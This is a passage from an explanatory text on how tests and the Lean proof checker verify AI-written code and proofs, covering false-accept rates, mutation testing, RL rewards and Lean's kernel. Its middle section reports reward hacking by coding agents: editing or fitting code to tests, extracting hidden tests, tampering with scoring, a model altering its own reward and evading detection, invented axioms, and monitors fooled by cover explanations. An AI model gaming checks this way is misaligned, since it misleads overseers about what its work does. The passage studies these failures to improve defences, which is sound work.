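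Maintainers make mistakes too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines fixes by coding agents that were supposed to make programs faster. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. For 17 of the 28 merged fixes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the old code, so they could not show that the fix had worked.

Patches can be rejected for reasons other than the quality of the code. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) analysed 600 rejected patches by agents and found that most went unmerged because reviewers abandoned them. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that only 35.7% of rejected agent patches reflected clear failures by the agent. METR's maintainers were paid to decide on every patch, so their verdicts are better evidence about the code than the merge rates of public projects.

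### What a pass is worth

How much a pass tells you depends on the task as well as the tests. Let c be the share of attempts that are right, and suppose that right attempts always pass and that wrong ones pass with probability f. Out of all attempts, a share c is right and passes, and a share (1 − c)f is wrong and passes. The share of passes that are wrong is therefore

(1 − c)f / ((1 − c)f + c)

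Passing the same tests is much weaker evidence that an attempt is right when the task is harder. Suppose f is 0.1, so the tests catch nine out of ten wrong attempts. If an agent gets tasks right half the time, 1,000 attempts produce 500 right passes and 50 wrong ones, so 9% of the passes are wrong. If it gets them right only 5% of the time, 1,000 attempts produce 50 right passes and 95 wrong ones, so 66% of the passes are wrong.

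Yu and colleagues' numbers give a rough estimate of f for SWE-bench Verified. Thirty agents attempting 500 tasks each make 15,000 attempts, of which 11,041 passed and 3,959 failed. If 2,184 of the passing attempts were wrong, and all the failed ones were too, then 6,143 attempts were wrong and about 36% of those passed. Using the lower count of 1,683 gives about 30%. Both figures are too low if the stronger tests still missed some wrong patches, or if some failed attempts were right.

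| Share of attempts that are right | Wrong passes if f = 0.1 | Wrong passes if f = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 4% |
| 50% | 9% | 26% |
| 20% | 29% | 59% |
| 5% | 66% | 87% |

False rejects make this worse by removing correct attempts from those that pass. If only half of the correct attempts pass, the 66% in the table rises to 79%.

Retrying until a patch passes doesn't make that patch more likely to be correct. With c at 5% and f at 10%, each attempt has a 14.5% chance of passing, so 20 independent attempts have about a 96% chance of producing at least one pass. But the first patch to pass still has about a two-in-three chance of being wrong. f would have to fall to about 0.6% to reduce that chance to one in ten.

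### Repairing the tests

One way to lower f is to write more tests, which language models can do with little effort. It is harder to know which tests are missing. A common guide is coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Measuring coverage identifies lines that are untested, but a line that runs may still be wrong. The page-counting function has one line in its body, so a single test gives it full coverage. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites research showing that, among suites with the same number of tests, coverage is not strongly correlated with how well a suite detects faults.

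Mutation testing measures more directly whether tests notice mistakes. A tool makes small faulty changes to a correct program and runs the tests on each changed version, called a mutant. If a test fails, it has "killed" the mutant. If all tests pass, the mutant has survived, and someone should probably add a test. The share of mutants killed is the mutation score. Here is a correct line from the web shop, followed by a mutant:

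```python
return (items + per_page - 1) // per_page
return (items + 9) // 10
```

The mutant passes the shop's three tests because they all use 10 products per page. It fails a test with 21 products and 5 per page, returning 3 instead of 5. *RM -RF* (2026) describes a large study at Meta in which many of the tests that engineers accepted substantially improved mutation scores without increasing line coverage.

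Yu and colleagues used both methods, having GPT-5 write extra tests in three rounds. The second round targeted lines near the fix that had not yet run (coverage). In the third, GPT-5 wrote plausible but wrong patches (mutants) that passed the existing tests, then wrote tests to reject them. In one task from the astronomy library Astropy, the code had to recognise the word "NO" in any mixture of capitals and small letters. A mutant accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No", and the existing tests included only the first two. The first round caught wrong patches in 190 of the 500 tasks, the second raised this to 198, and the third raised it to 251. The process cost about $2.50 per task, or $1,250 for the benchmark.

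The price doesn't include the manual check that found overly strict tests in 53 tasks. Some mutants are also useless because they fail to compile or duplicate each other. Others, discussed in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026), behave exactly like the original program, so no correct test can kill them. Yu and colleagues had three models vote on whether a mutant behaved differently from the fix, and the verdicts agreed with human judgement on 98 of 100 mutants. A bigger limitation is that their method needs a known correct fix, which nobody has when an agent is writing a program for the first time. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) notes that models are often shown the code they are writing tests for, so they may copy a bug into the expected answers.

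Human review is slower. For a new version of SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues had 23 engineers spend 404 hours checking tasks that AI agents had flagged as faulty. If a test required something missing from the task description, the engineers usually added it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the developers' fix, then wrote a solution from the new description alone. The repair counted only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This is a good check that the task is possible, but other correct solutions could still fail the tests.

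Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. The number that had been giving wrong verdicts may be lower than 480, because 223 of the repairs changed only files used in grading, for instance to stop the software from running a whole project's tests when it needed only a few.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applies a stricter standard of evidence in its audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training agents. When a model flags a test as too strict, an agent has to write a patch that follows the description but differs from the developers' fix in the disputed detail. The flag counts only if the test rejects that patch. A model still has to judge whether the alternative is reasonable. Flawed tasks are also hard to repair. The paper accepted 184 of 588 attempts, after checking that the new descriptions did not give away the solution and that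 the repaired tasks passed the audit again.

On the 642 tasks that remain in the new version of Pro, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%. The repairs removed many false rejects but did much less to reduce false accepts. The engineers wrote almost no new tests, though they discarded 33 tasks whose tests they found insufficient. In 97 Pro tasks, Yu and colleagues' stronger tests had rejected patches that passed Pro's own tests. Dan and colleagues discarded only 89 tasks for any reason, so some of the patches behind the 99.4% may still be wrong.

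## Tests and proof checks as rewards, and how agents game them

AI companies use tests and proof checkers to train models, not only to grade finished ones. A wrong result during training changes the model itself rather than just distorting its score, because training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever passed.

### From a verdict to a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and receives a numerical reward for each attempt. Training then adjusts the model to make attempts with high rewards more likely. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero this way. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program checked answers to mathematics problems by comparing the final result with the known one, and answers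 to competition programming problems by compiling the code and running it on a set of tests.

DeepSeek also rewarded answers for following a set format. In the simplest version, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, an attempt gets 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training then uses each attempt's reward relative to the others in its group:

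A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

r_i is the reward of attempt i, G is the number of attempts in the group, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Training makes attempts with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely. The method also limits how much the model can change in one step.

If a share p of the group passes, the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Each passing attempt scores √((1 − p)/p), and each failing one scores −√(p/(1 − p)). With 8 passes out of 16, passing attempts score 1 and failing ones −1. With one pass out of 16, that attempt scores √15, or about 3.9, and the others about −0.26. If all attempts pass or all fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

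*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the formula gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or wrong. This is useful on hard questions, where the model most needs to learn from its rare successes. But if the only pass among the 16 answers is a false accept, it gets almost four times the score of a correct answer to a question the model solves half the time. A false reject also does damage, because it makes the model less likely to produce a correct solution.

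R1-Zero's accuracy on a competition for strong American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, without human-written solutions to imitate. Guo and colleagues avoided using a neural network as the judge for reasoning tasks because they had observed that models learn to game such judges in long training runs. They also used little of this training for software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long.

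### Lean as a source of rewards

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to prove theorems by reinforcement learning, with Lean checking its proofs. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system builds a proof from tactics, small programs that each transform what remains to be proved. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how long the rest of the proof will be, and a search program tries the most promising ones in Lean. The system loses one point for each tactic, so shorter proofs score higher. If a proof splits into several parts, only the longest part counts towards the score.

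AlphaProof needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so a language model translated about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million formal statements, a process called autoformalization. The system was assigned at random to prove or disprove each one. A translation that changed a problem's meaning was still useful, because Lean could check a proof or disproof of the new statement. Training only requires a statement worth attempting, though solving the original problem also requires a faithful translation. Because disproofs were allowed, the system could also succeed legitimately when a statement was false.

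At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition. Together with a separate geometry system, it earned a silver-medal score, although it took days of computation.

The provers of 2026 learn from Lean's error messages as well as from whether a proof passes. The 560-billion-parameter model in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) receives each message with its location in the proof, then tries again. If it keeps failing, it can write a sketch, which proves the main theorem from several smaller statements and leaves the placeholder `sorry` where their proofs should go. It then tries to prove these statements one by one. With up to 220 attempts per problem, it solved 41.5% of PutnamBench, a collection of problems from an undergraduate competition.

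Error messages are useful partly because many different wrong proofs produce the same message. *Compile to Compress* (2026) uses this to train a prover to correct its mistakes from Lean's output. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses the location of the first error to determine the reward for individual tactics. If the whole proof received a single score, a bad tenth step would also make the prover less likely to repeat the nine good steps before it. *OProver* (2026) lists several other provers that refine their proofs in response to Lean's feedback.

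Training with these rewards requires many checks. The company Axiom uses its own Lean service to train models, among other things, and *Releasing AXLE* (Schneidman, Xin and Cummins, 2026) reports that the service had handled millions of internal requests by March. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) tests models that predict Lean's feedback, including as part of the reward. But these models can be wrong where Lean would be right, so using them in the reward brings back the kind of judge that DeepSeek avoided.

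### Repeated attempts against a weak checker

Suppose an agent cannot solve a task, but the checker wrongly passes each of its attempts with probability 0.02. For a single attempt, the verdict is right 98% of the time. The chance of at least one false accept in n independent attempts is

1 − 0.98^n

If an agent cannot do a task and the checker wrongly passes 2% of its attempts independently, the chance that at least one wrong solution passes is 28% for 16 attempts, 87% for 100, and 99% for the 220 attempts that LongCat-Flash-Prover had. Anyone who runs the agent 100 times on such a task and keeps whatever passes will usually end up with a wrong solution. To reduce the chance to 5% over 100 attempts, the checker could wrongly pass only about one attempt in 2,000.

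The calculation assumes that every wrong attempt has the same chance of passing the tests. If the 2% came entirely from one task in fifty whose tests accept anything, 100 attempts would be no more likely to get a wrong answer accepted than one. But an agent that reads the error messages and changes its approach may find a gap in the tests faster than random attempts would.

False accepts also add up during training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. If three of the questions in each step were impossible for the model, and a checker like this one wrongly accepted 2% of the answers to them, there would be about one false accept per step, or about 10,000 over the run. Most would be the only pass in their group, so they would get the large score of 3.9. The rate would also rise above 2%, because each of these scores makes the behaviour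 that was wrongly accepted more likely.

### How agents game coding tasks

Reward hacking means getting a good score from a checker without doing the task the score was meant to measure. On coding tasks, agents have fitted their answers to particular tests, changed the tests, and interfered with the scoring program, for example by tampering with the clock it uses to measure speed.

A gamed pass is usually hard to tell from a real one. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem with tests that contradict the task. In the web shop example, the description would require 3 pages for 21 products, while a test would require 4. In a second version, one test would require 3 and another 4 for the same input. The agent is told to follow the description and to stop and report any faulty test, so an agent that passes has almost certainly broken its instructions.

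ImpossibleBench altered tests in 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 competition problems from LiveCodeBench so that an agent could pass only by violating the task's instructions. The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered test and 54% of those with two contradictory tests. It passed 2.9% of the competition problems with one altered test. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods.

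Models with higher scores on the original benchmarks generally cheated more, but the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cheating was also more common on tasks whose original versions were easy, perhaps because an agent has to understand the code before it can find a shortcut. These rates come from tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, so they do not carry over to ordinary work, where it can also pass by doing the task.

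Those models were from 2025, but newer ones also game their tasks. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks that could be solved properly or through a planted shortcut. It classed 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking, and agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. The tasks were artificial and covered only three kinds of shortcut.

In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates were much lower, from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against drawing general conclusions from such comparisons, because the rates depend on how much of the scoring an agent can see, how many runs it gets and who decides what counts as an exploit.

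The survey points to one comparison as suggestive. DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model as R1-Zero but without its reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%, compared with R1-Zero's 13.9%. The rewards alone may not explain the higher rate. DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of training R1-Zero on example answers, and the model followed instructions poorly, scoring 46.6% on a test of this, compared with 83.3% for the final R1. Some evidence also suggests that gaming spreads from one task to another. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Carson Denison and others, in which models trained on simple tasks that could be gamed went on to game more complex ones. Some changed their own reward function and avoided detection.

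Gaming can make it almost impossible to measure what a model can do. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it used intermediate submissions to obtain information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted such runs:

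| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. Counting those attempts as failures may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks properly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting them as successes mixes its ability to do the tasks with its ability to get around the scoring. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. OpenAI had to approve the publication, but METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions.

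### Hiding tests, changing instructions and monitoring

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating on the impossible SWE-bench tasks fell to almost zero, but the agents solved fewer of the ordinary tasks because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored most of the lost performance and prevented the simplest form of cheating, although agents could still fit their code to the tests they had read.

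GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour in METR's tasks shows that tests have to be isolated as well as hidden. An agent's code may be able to read tests or answers stored on the machine where it runs. Running the final grading in a clean container, as SWE-bench does, prevents this only if no earlier submission runs next to the hidden tests and returns detailed output.

Hidden tests provide less protection in training because the reward depends on them, even though the model never sees them. If wrong code passes because a test is missing, training makes that kind of code more likely, whether or not the model has information about why it passed.

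Instructions had very different effects depending on the model and the task. The strictest version told agents to stop if they found a faulty test and not to tailor their code to it. Zhong and colleagues also tried letting agents end a task by asking for a person to step in. All the results in this table are for tasks with contradictory tests:

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
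|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instead of loose instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instead of loose instructions | LiveCodeBench | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Strict instead of loose instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict instead of loose instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to call a person | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to call a person | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

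The option to call a person worked well for the OpenAI models, probably because it gave them another way to end a task they could not pass, much as AlphaProof could disprove a false statement. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. In BAITBENCH, instructions about valid methods reduced reward hacking by only 6.2 percentage points. Strict wording takes little effort and is worth using, but the drop from 92% to 1% looks like the best case rather than the usual one.

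A second model can also read the agent's work and flag cheating. On the LiveCodeBench tasks, such monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating. On the SWE-bench tasks, which involve many files, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%. One task asked the agent to stop using outdated names for database settings, but the altered test required the code to prefer an outdated name when both were present. The agent wrote code to satisfy the test and described this as backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted the explanation.

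A monitor that misses many cases offers little protection against repeated attempts. If it catches 60% of false accepts, the 2% false-accept rate in the earlier example falls to 0.8%, but 100 attempts at an impossible task still have a 55% chance of producing at least one uncaught false accept.

Using the monitor's verdict as a reward is risky because the model can learn to game the monitor too. METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI does not train its models on whether their written reasoning looks acceptable, since such training could teach them to hide their intentions. METR also warns that a drop in visible cheating in future models might only mean that the models have become better at evading detection.

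### Gaming a Lean check

A Lean proof must cover every case in the theorem, so there is no list of test inputs for an agent to memorise. But an agent can still try to prove a different theorem or assume what it should prove. The LongCat team added a check to its training that looks for proofs that change the theorem's conditions or use axioms the model has invented, since Lean accepts axioms without proof.

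Lean allows users to declare axioms, so an agent can invent a false one without exploiting any bug, and a proof that uses it can be valid given that axiom. The defence is to decide in advance which axioms are allowed. *FormalQualBench*, a benchmark from the company Math Inc., consists of theorems at the level of PhD qualifying exams in mathematics. It checks submissions with a program called comparator and permits only the three axioms that ordinary Lean mathematics uses.

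In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He was discussing the concern that agents might look for errors in the kernel instead of writing a real proof. His more reassuring observation is compatible with agents trying the tricks described above, because an agent that invents an axiom doesn't need a kernel error. The trick works only if nobody checks the proof's assumptions.

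DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an earlier prover, is harder to reconcile with Breitner's remark. According to *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), the prover's own developers reported that its smaller version had exploited a bug in Lean. Because of the bug, one of Lean's commands could report success after leaving a gap in the proof, without the usual warning. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) identifies at least three claimed proofs that passed this way. The bug was in the software around the kernel, so the theorem never went through the kernel's ordinary check. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

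The two accounts can be reconciled if Breitner meant deliberate attempts to find bugs. A prover that makes many proof attempts can trigger a bug by accident, and training will then reinforce whatever triggered it. Nobody has seen an agent go looking for kernel bugs, but that is little evidence of how often training might hit one by accident. If one proof attempt in a million triggered such a bug, 100 attempts would almost certainly miss it, but a million would have a 63% chance of finding it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* therefore recommends using the strictest available verification during training as well as when grading the finished prover.

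## How Lean checks a proof

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a program of that type. Lean therefore checks a proof by type checking it, the same kind of check that catches a program adding 1 to the text "7".

### Proofs as programs

Let P and Q be any two statements, such as "it is raining" and "it is cold". If "P and Q" is true, then so is "Q and P". In Lean, the theorem and its proof take three lines:

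```lean
theorem swap_and (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun h =>
    And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line states the theorem. `Prop` is the type of all statements, so `(P Q : Prop)` means that P and Q can be any statements. The claim comes after the colon, and the proof comes after `:=`. In the claim, ∧ means "and" and the arrow means "implies".

The second line begins a function whose input, `h`, is a proof of P ∧ Q. Such a proof is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q. On the third line, `h.right` takes the proof of Q out of the pair, `h.left` takes out the proof of P, and `And.intro` joins them in the opposite order to make a proof of Q ∧ P.

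A Python function that turns (3, "a") into ("a", 3) does the same thing with data. If the third line of the Lean code had `h.left` and `h.right` the wrong way round, the function would return a proof of P ∧ Q, and Lean would report a type mismatch without checking whether P or Q is true.

Logicians call this match between proofs and programs the Curry–Howard correspondence. Lean's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, builds up the usual parts of logic from it:

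| Statement | What a proof of it consists of |
|---|---|
| P and Q | a proof of P and a proof of Q |
| P or Q | a proof of P, or a proof of Q |
| P implies Q | a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q |
| not P | a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of `False` |
| for every n, P(n) | a function that takes any n and returns a proof of P(n) |
| there is an n with P(n) | a particular n and a proof of P(n) |

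`False` is a type with no elements, so it has no proof unless the logic contains a contradiction. A proof of "for every n, P(n)" is a function that takes n and returns a proof of P(n), so the type of its output depends on the value of its input. Most programming languages don't have such dependent types.

### Natural numbers and proof by computation

Lean has few built-in types. Users define most of the others as inductive types, by listing every way to build an element. The natural numbers, which are the whole numbers from 0 upwards, need only two:

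```lean
inductive Nat where
  | zero : Nat
  | succ : Nat → Nat
```

Lean defines the natural numbers as a type that contains zero, the successor (next number) of every natural number, and nothing else. The number 2 is `succ (succ zero)`. As a reply in *What can we prove* (Boldt, 2025) points out, this definition includes some facts that other systems need as axioms, such as the existence of 0.

A function that handles both zero and successors covers every natural number. Lean's *Inductive Types* defines addition by recursion on the second number. In a shorter notation, the definition is:

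```lean
def plus : Nat → Nat → Nat
  | a, .zero   => a
  | a, .succ b => .succ (plus a b)
```

The first rule makes a + 0 equal to a. The second makes a plus the successor of b equal to the successor of a + b. These two rules are enough to compute 2 + 2:

2 + 2 = succ (2 + 1) = succ (succ (2 + 0)) = succ (succ 2) = 4

The complete proof of 2 + 2 = 4 in Lean is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which proves only that something equals itself. The kernel accepts it because both sides compute to the same number. Two expressions are definitionally equal if they become the same when the kernel computes them and unfolds their definitions.

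Counting successors would take too long for large numbers, so the kernel has a shortcut that uses ordinary fast arithmetic. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing independent proof checkers, makes clear that this shortcut is part of the trusted base.

Computation alone can't prove every simple equation. It can prove n + 0 = n, which follows directly from the first rule of addition, but not 0 + n = n, because the rules depend on whether the second number is zero or a successor, and n could be either. For real numbers, even 2 + 3 = 5 needs more than computation, because Mathlib constructs the reals from infinite sequences of fractions.

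According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel may find that a is definitionally equal to b and b to c, but fail to find that a is definitionally equal to c. Some terms also make the kernel run forever. Both problems are very rare in practice, and they can only make the kernel fail to accept a correct proof, not accept a false one.

We need induction to prove 0 + n = n. Every inductive type comes with a function called a recursor. For the natural numbers, the recursor takes a value for zero and a way to get from the value for n to the value for n + 1, and produces a value for every number. This is a recursive definition like the one for addition if the values are numbers, and a proof by induction if they are proofs.

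Recursors also rule out circular arguments. A function meant to prove a statement about n could call itself on the same n. It would appear to have the right type but would never return a proof. Lean prevents this by translating every recursive proof into a form that is certain to finish, and rejects the proof if no such translation exists.

### From source text to verdict

Here is the proof by induction that 0 + n = n, as someone might write it:

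```lean
theorem zero_plus : ∀ n : Nat, 0 + n = n := by
  intro n
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => rw [Nat.add_succ, ih]
```

The symbol ∀ means "for every". A parser first turns this text into a tree of commands and expressions. The elaborator then fills in what the author left out, such as the type of 0 (here, a natural number) and which of Lean's many kinds of addition the plus sign stands for.

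The word `by` tells the elaborator to build the proof by running tactics. Lean calls what remains to be proved the goal:

| Step | What remains to be proved |
|---|---|
| Start | 0 + n = n for every n |
| `intro n` | 0 + n = n for one n, which could be any number |
| `induction n` | 0 + 0 = 0, and also 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1, assuming `ih`: 0 + k = k |
| `rfl` | 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1 |
| `rw [Nat.add_succ]` | (0 + k) + 1 = k + 1 |
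| `rw [ih]` | nothing |

The tactic `rw` rewrites the goal using an equation. `Nat.add_succ` is the second rule of addition, and `ih` is the induction hypothesis, the assumption that the theorem holds for k. The last rewrite leaves k + 1 = k + 1, which `rw` proves automatically. Without `ih`, Lean would have shown the goal that was still unproved.

While the tactics run, they build a proof term, a complete program without any tactics in it. The term from `rw` is long and hard to read, but a person can write a shorter one for the same theorem:

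```lean
theorem zero_plus : ∀ n : Nat, 0 + n = n :=
  Nat.rec (motive := fun m => 0 + m = m)
    rfl
    (fun k ih => congrArg Nat.succ ih)
```

`Nat.rec` is the recursor, and `motive` is the statement to prove for each number m. The third line proves that statement for 0. The last line takes a proof that 0 + k = k and adds 1 to both sides.

The elaborator passes the proof term to the kernel, which computes the term's type and compares it with the stated theorem. In the last line, the function returns a proof of succ (0 + k) = succ k, while the recursor requires a proof of 0 + succ k = succ k. These two statements are definitionally equal by the second rule of addition. The third line also type-checks, because 0 + 0 computes to 0. The whole term therefore has the type "for every n, 0 + n = n", and the kernel accepts the theorem. The editor shows two blue check marks next to the theorem.

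From then on, other proofs can use the theorem regardless of how it was proved. The kernel treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so replacing a long proof with a short one doesn't affect later work.

### Why a faulty tactic cannot prove a false theorem

Some tactics are large programs that search for a proof, and anyone can write new ones. These programs will contain bugs, but a tactic can only produce a proof term, which the kernel then checks. One example in the slide set *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) is a proof that 3 is odd because it equals 2k + 1 with k = 2. Lean rejects the proof because 2·2 + 1 is 5, although k = 1 would be correct. A buggy tactic may therefore fail to prove a true theorem, but it can't make a correct kernel accept a false one.

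The same holds for an AI model, because the kernel's check doesn't depend on who wrote the term or how they found it. AlphaProof could therefore try huge numbers of tactics suggested by a neural network. A proof assistant with this design meets the de Bruijn criterion, which means that to believe a proof, you need to trust only a small proof checker, not the programs that searched for it.

Readers have to trust the elaborator more than the tactics, because it also translates the statement of the theorem. If the translation differs from what the reader thinks the statement means, the kernel will correctly check a different theorem. Tactics are programs that run on the user's computer, so a malicious one could tamper with the software around the kernel. The kernel can also only check what reaches it, and the bug that DeepSeek's prover exploited let a theorem bypass the kernel's ordinary check.

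### The three standard axioms

The proof of 0 + n = n uses no axioms, but most modern mathematics needs some. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three, which Lean's textbook explains in detail.

The axiom `propext`, short for propositional extensionality, makes two statements equal if each implies the other. A proof can then replace a statement with an equivalent one anywhere, even inside a longer statement.

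The axiom `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat different objects as the same. In arithmetic modulo 7, for example, 3 and 10 are the same because both leave remainder 3 when divided by 7. Lean can form a new type, called a quotient, from the natural numbers and the relation "leaves the same remainder", and the axiom makes 3 and 10 equal in that type. It also implies that two functions are equal if they return the same output for every input, so two correct tests for prime numbers are the same function even if one runs faster.

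`Classical.choice` produces an element of any type that has at least one, without giving a method for finding it. Lean can't compile a definition that gets its value this way into a program, so authors have to mark the definition `noncomputable`.

Together, the three axioms imply that every statement P is either true or false, which is known as the law of the excluded middle. The proof in Lean's library uses a trick. Consider two properties that a statement x might have:

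- U: x equals `True`, or P holds.
- V: x equals `False`, or P holds.

`True` has U and `False` has V, so `Classical.choice` can pick a statement u that has U and a statement v that has V. By the definitions of U and V, either P holds, or u is `True` and v is `False`. If P held, every statement would have both properties. U and V would then be equal by the other two axioms, and choosing from them would give the same statement both times. So if u is `True` and v is `False`, P can't hold, because u and v are different. Therefore either P or "not P" is true.

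### Gaps and compiled code

Authors often want to outline a proof before writing the details. They can put `sorry` wherever a proof is missing, and Lean accepts the file with a warning. `sorry` uses an axiom called `sorryAx`, which proves any statement. Leaving proofs unfinished in this way makes it easy to share work on a large project. In the Simons Foundation article, de Moura compares the mathematician to a program manager who designs the architecture while people around the world fill in the holes.

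The warning appears only where someone wrote `sorry`. A theorem that relies on an unfinished one from another file still gets its two blue check marks. To find such gaps, a user can write `#print axioms` followed by the theorem's name, and Lean lists every axiom that the proof uses, directly or through other theorems. For `zero_plus`, it reports that there are none. Lean's guide to validating proofs explains the other possible results:

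| Axioms listed | Meaning |
|---|---|
| only `propext`, `Classical.choice` or `Quot.sound` | an ordinary Lean proof |
| `sorryAx` | a gap in this proof or in one it relies on |
| `Lean.trustCompiler`, or a name containing `_native` | the proof relies on the result of compiled code |
| anything else | someone has added an assumption |

Lean's kernel is slow at long computations, so some proofs use compiled code. The tactic `decide` proves statements such as 2 + 2 ≠ 5 by running a procedure that answers yes or no, and the kernel carries out every step. This could take very long for a computation like the check of AlphaEvolve's 593 spheres. The tactic `native_decide` instead compiles the procedure into machine code, runs it and adds the answer as an axiom.

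This adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base, along with the C compiler it uses and any faster code that a library substitutes for a definition. If the faster code gives a different answer from the definition for even one input, someone can use the difference to prove a false statement.

Until early 2026, all proofs that relied on compiled code listed the same general axioms, including `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since version 4.29.0, each compiled computation has had its own axiom, so a reader can see exactly which results a proof takes from compiled code (Breitner 2026, *Heads up*).

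### What Lean's logic rests on

Even a perfect kernel would be useless if Lean's logic contained a contradiction, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in early set theory in 1901, when he considered the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. If this set contains itself, then it doesn't, and if it doesn't, then it does. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes the two solutions from that decade. Ernst Zermelo restricted which sets exist, and Russell introduced types, which make it impossible to write down such a set.

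Lean follows Russell's approach and arranges its types in levels, called universes. The type of natural numbers belongs to `Type 0`, which belongs to `Type 1`, and each universe belongs to the next in this way, so no type contains itself.

Inductive types need a restriction too. Suppose someone defined a type `Bad` whose elements are built from proofs that `Bad` has no elements. Any element would contain a proof that it can't exist, so `Bad` must be empty. But this argument is a proof that `Bad` has no elements, so we could use it to build an element of `Bad`, which is a contradiction. Lean's kernel rejects definitions of this form.

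To show that such a logic has no other contradictions, logicians translate it into set theory. In 1997 Benjamin Werner showed how to translate ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, into a type theory like Lean's, and how to translate a version of that type theory back into set theory. In his 2019 master's thesis, Mario Carneiro translated Lean's own logic, including its three axioms, into set theory. His translation would turn any contradiction in Lean's logic into a contradiction in set theory.

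However, Carneiro's translation needs slightly more than ZFC. Each of Lean's universes must correspond to a collection of sets so large that the usual ways of building bigger sets never lead out of it. The size of such a collection is called an inaccessible cardinal, and if ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that any exist. Lean has infinitely many universes, but any single proof uses only finitely many, so Carneiro assumes that for every number n, there are at least n inaccessible cardinals. Set theorists consider this a fairly weak assumption.

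Nobody can completely remove the need for trust. Kurt Gödel proved in his second incompleteness theorem that a consistent system with clearly stated rules and enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Lean's logic is such a system. A stronger system can prove that Lean's logic is consistent, but we would then have to trust the stronger system. A proof of consistency within Lean wouldn't help either, because an inconsistent logic can prove every statement, including its own consistency.

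Mathematicians have worked with ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction, which is further evidence that it is consistent. Lean is much more likely to accept a false theorem because of a bug in its kernel than because of a contradiction in its logic.

### Mathlib

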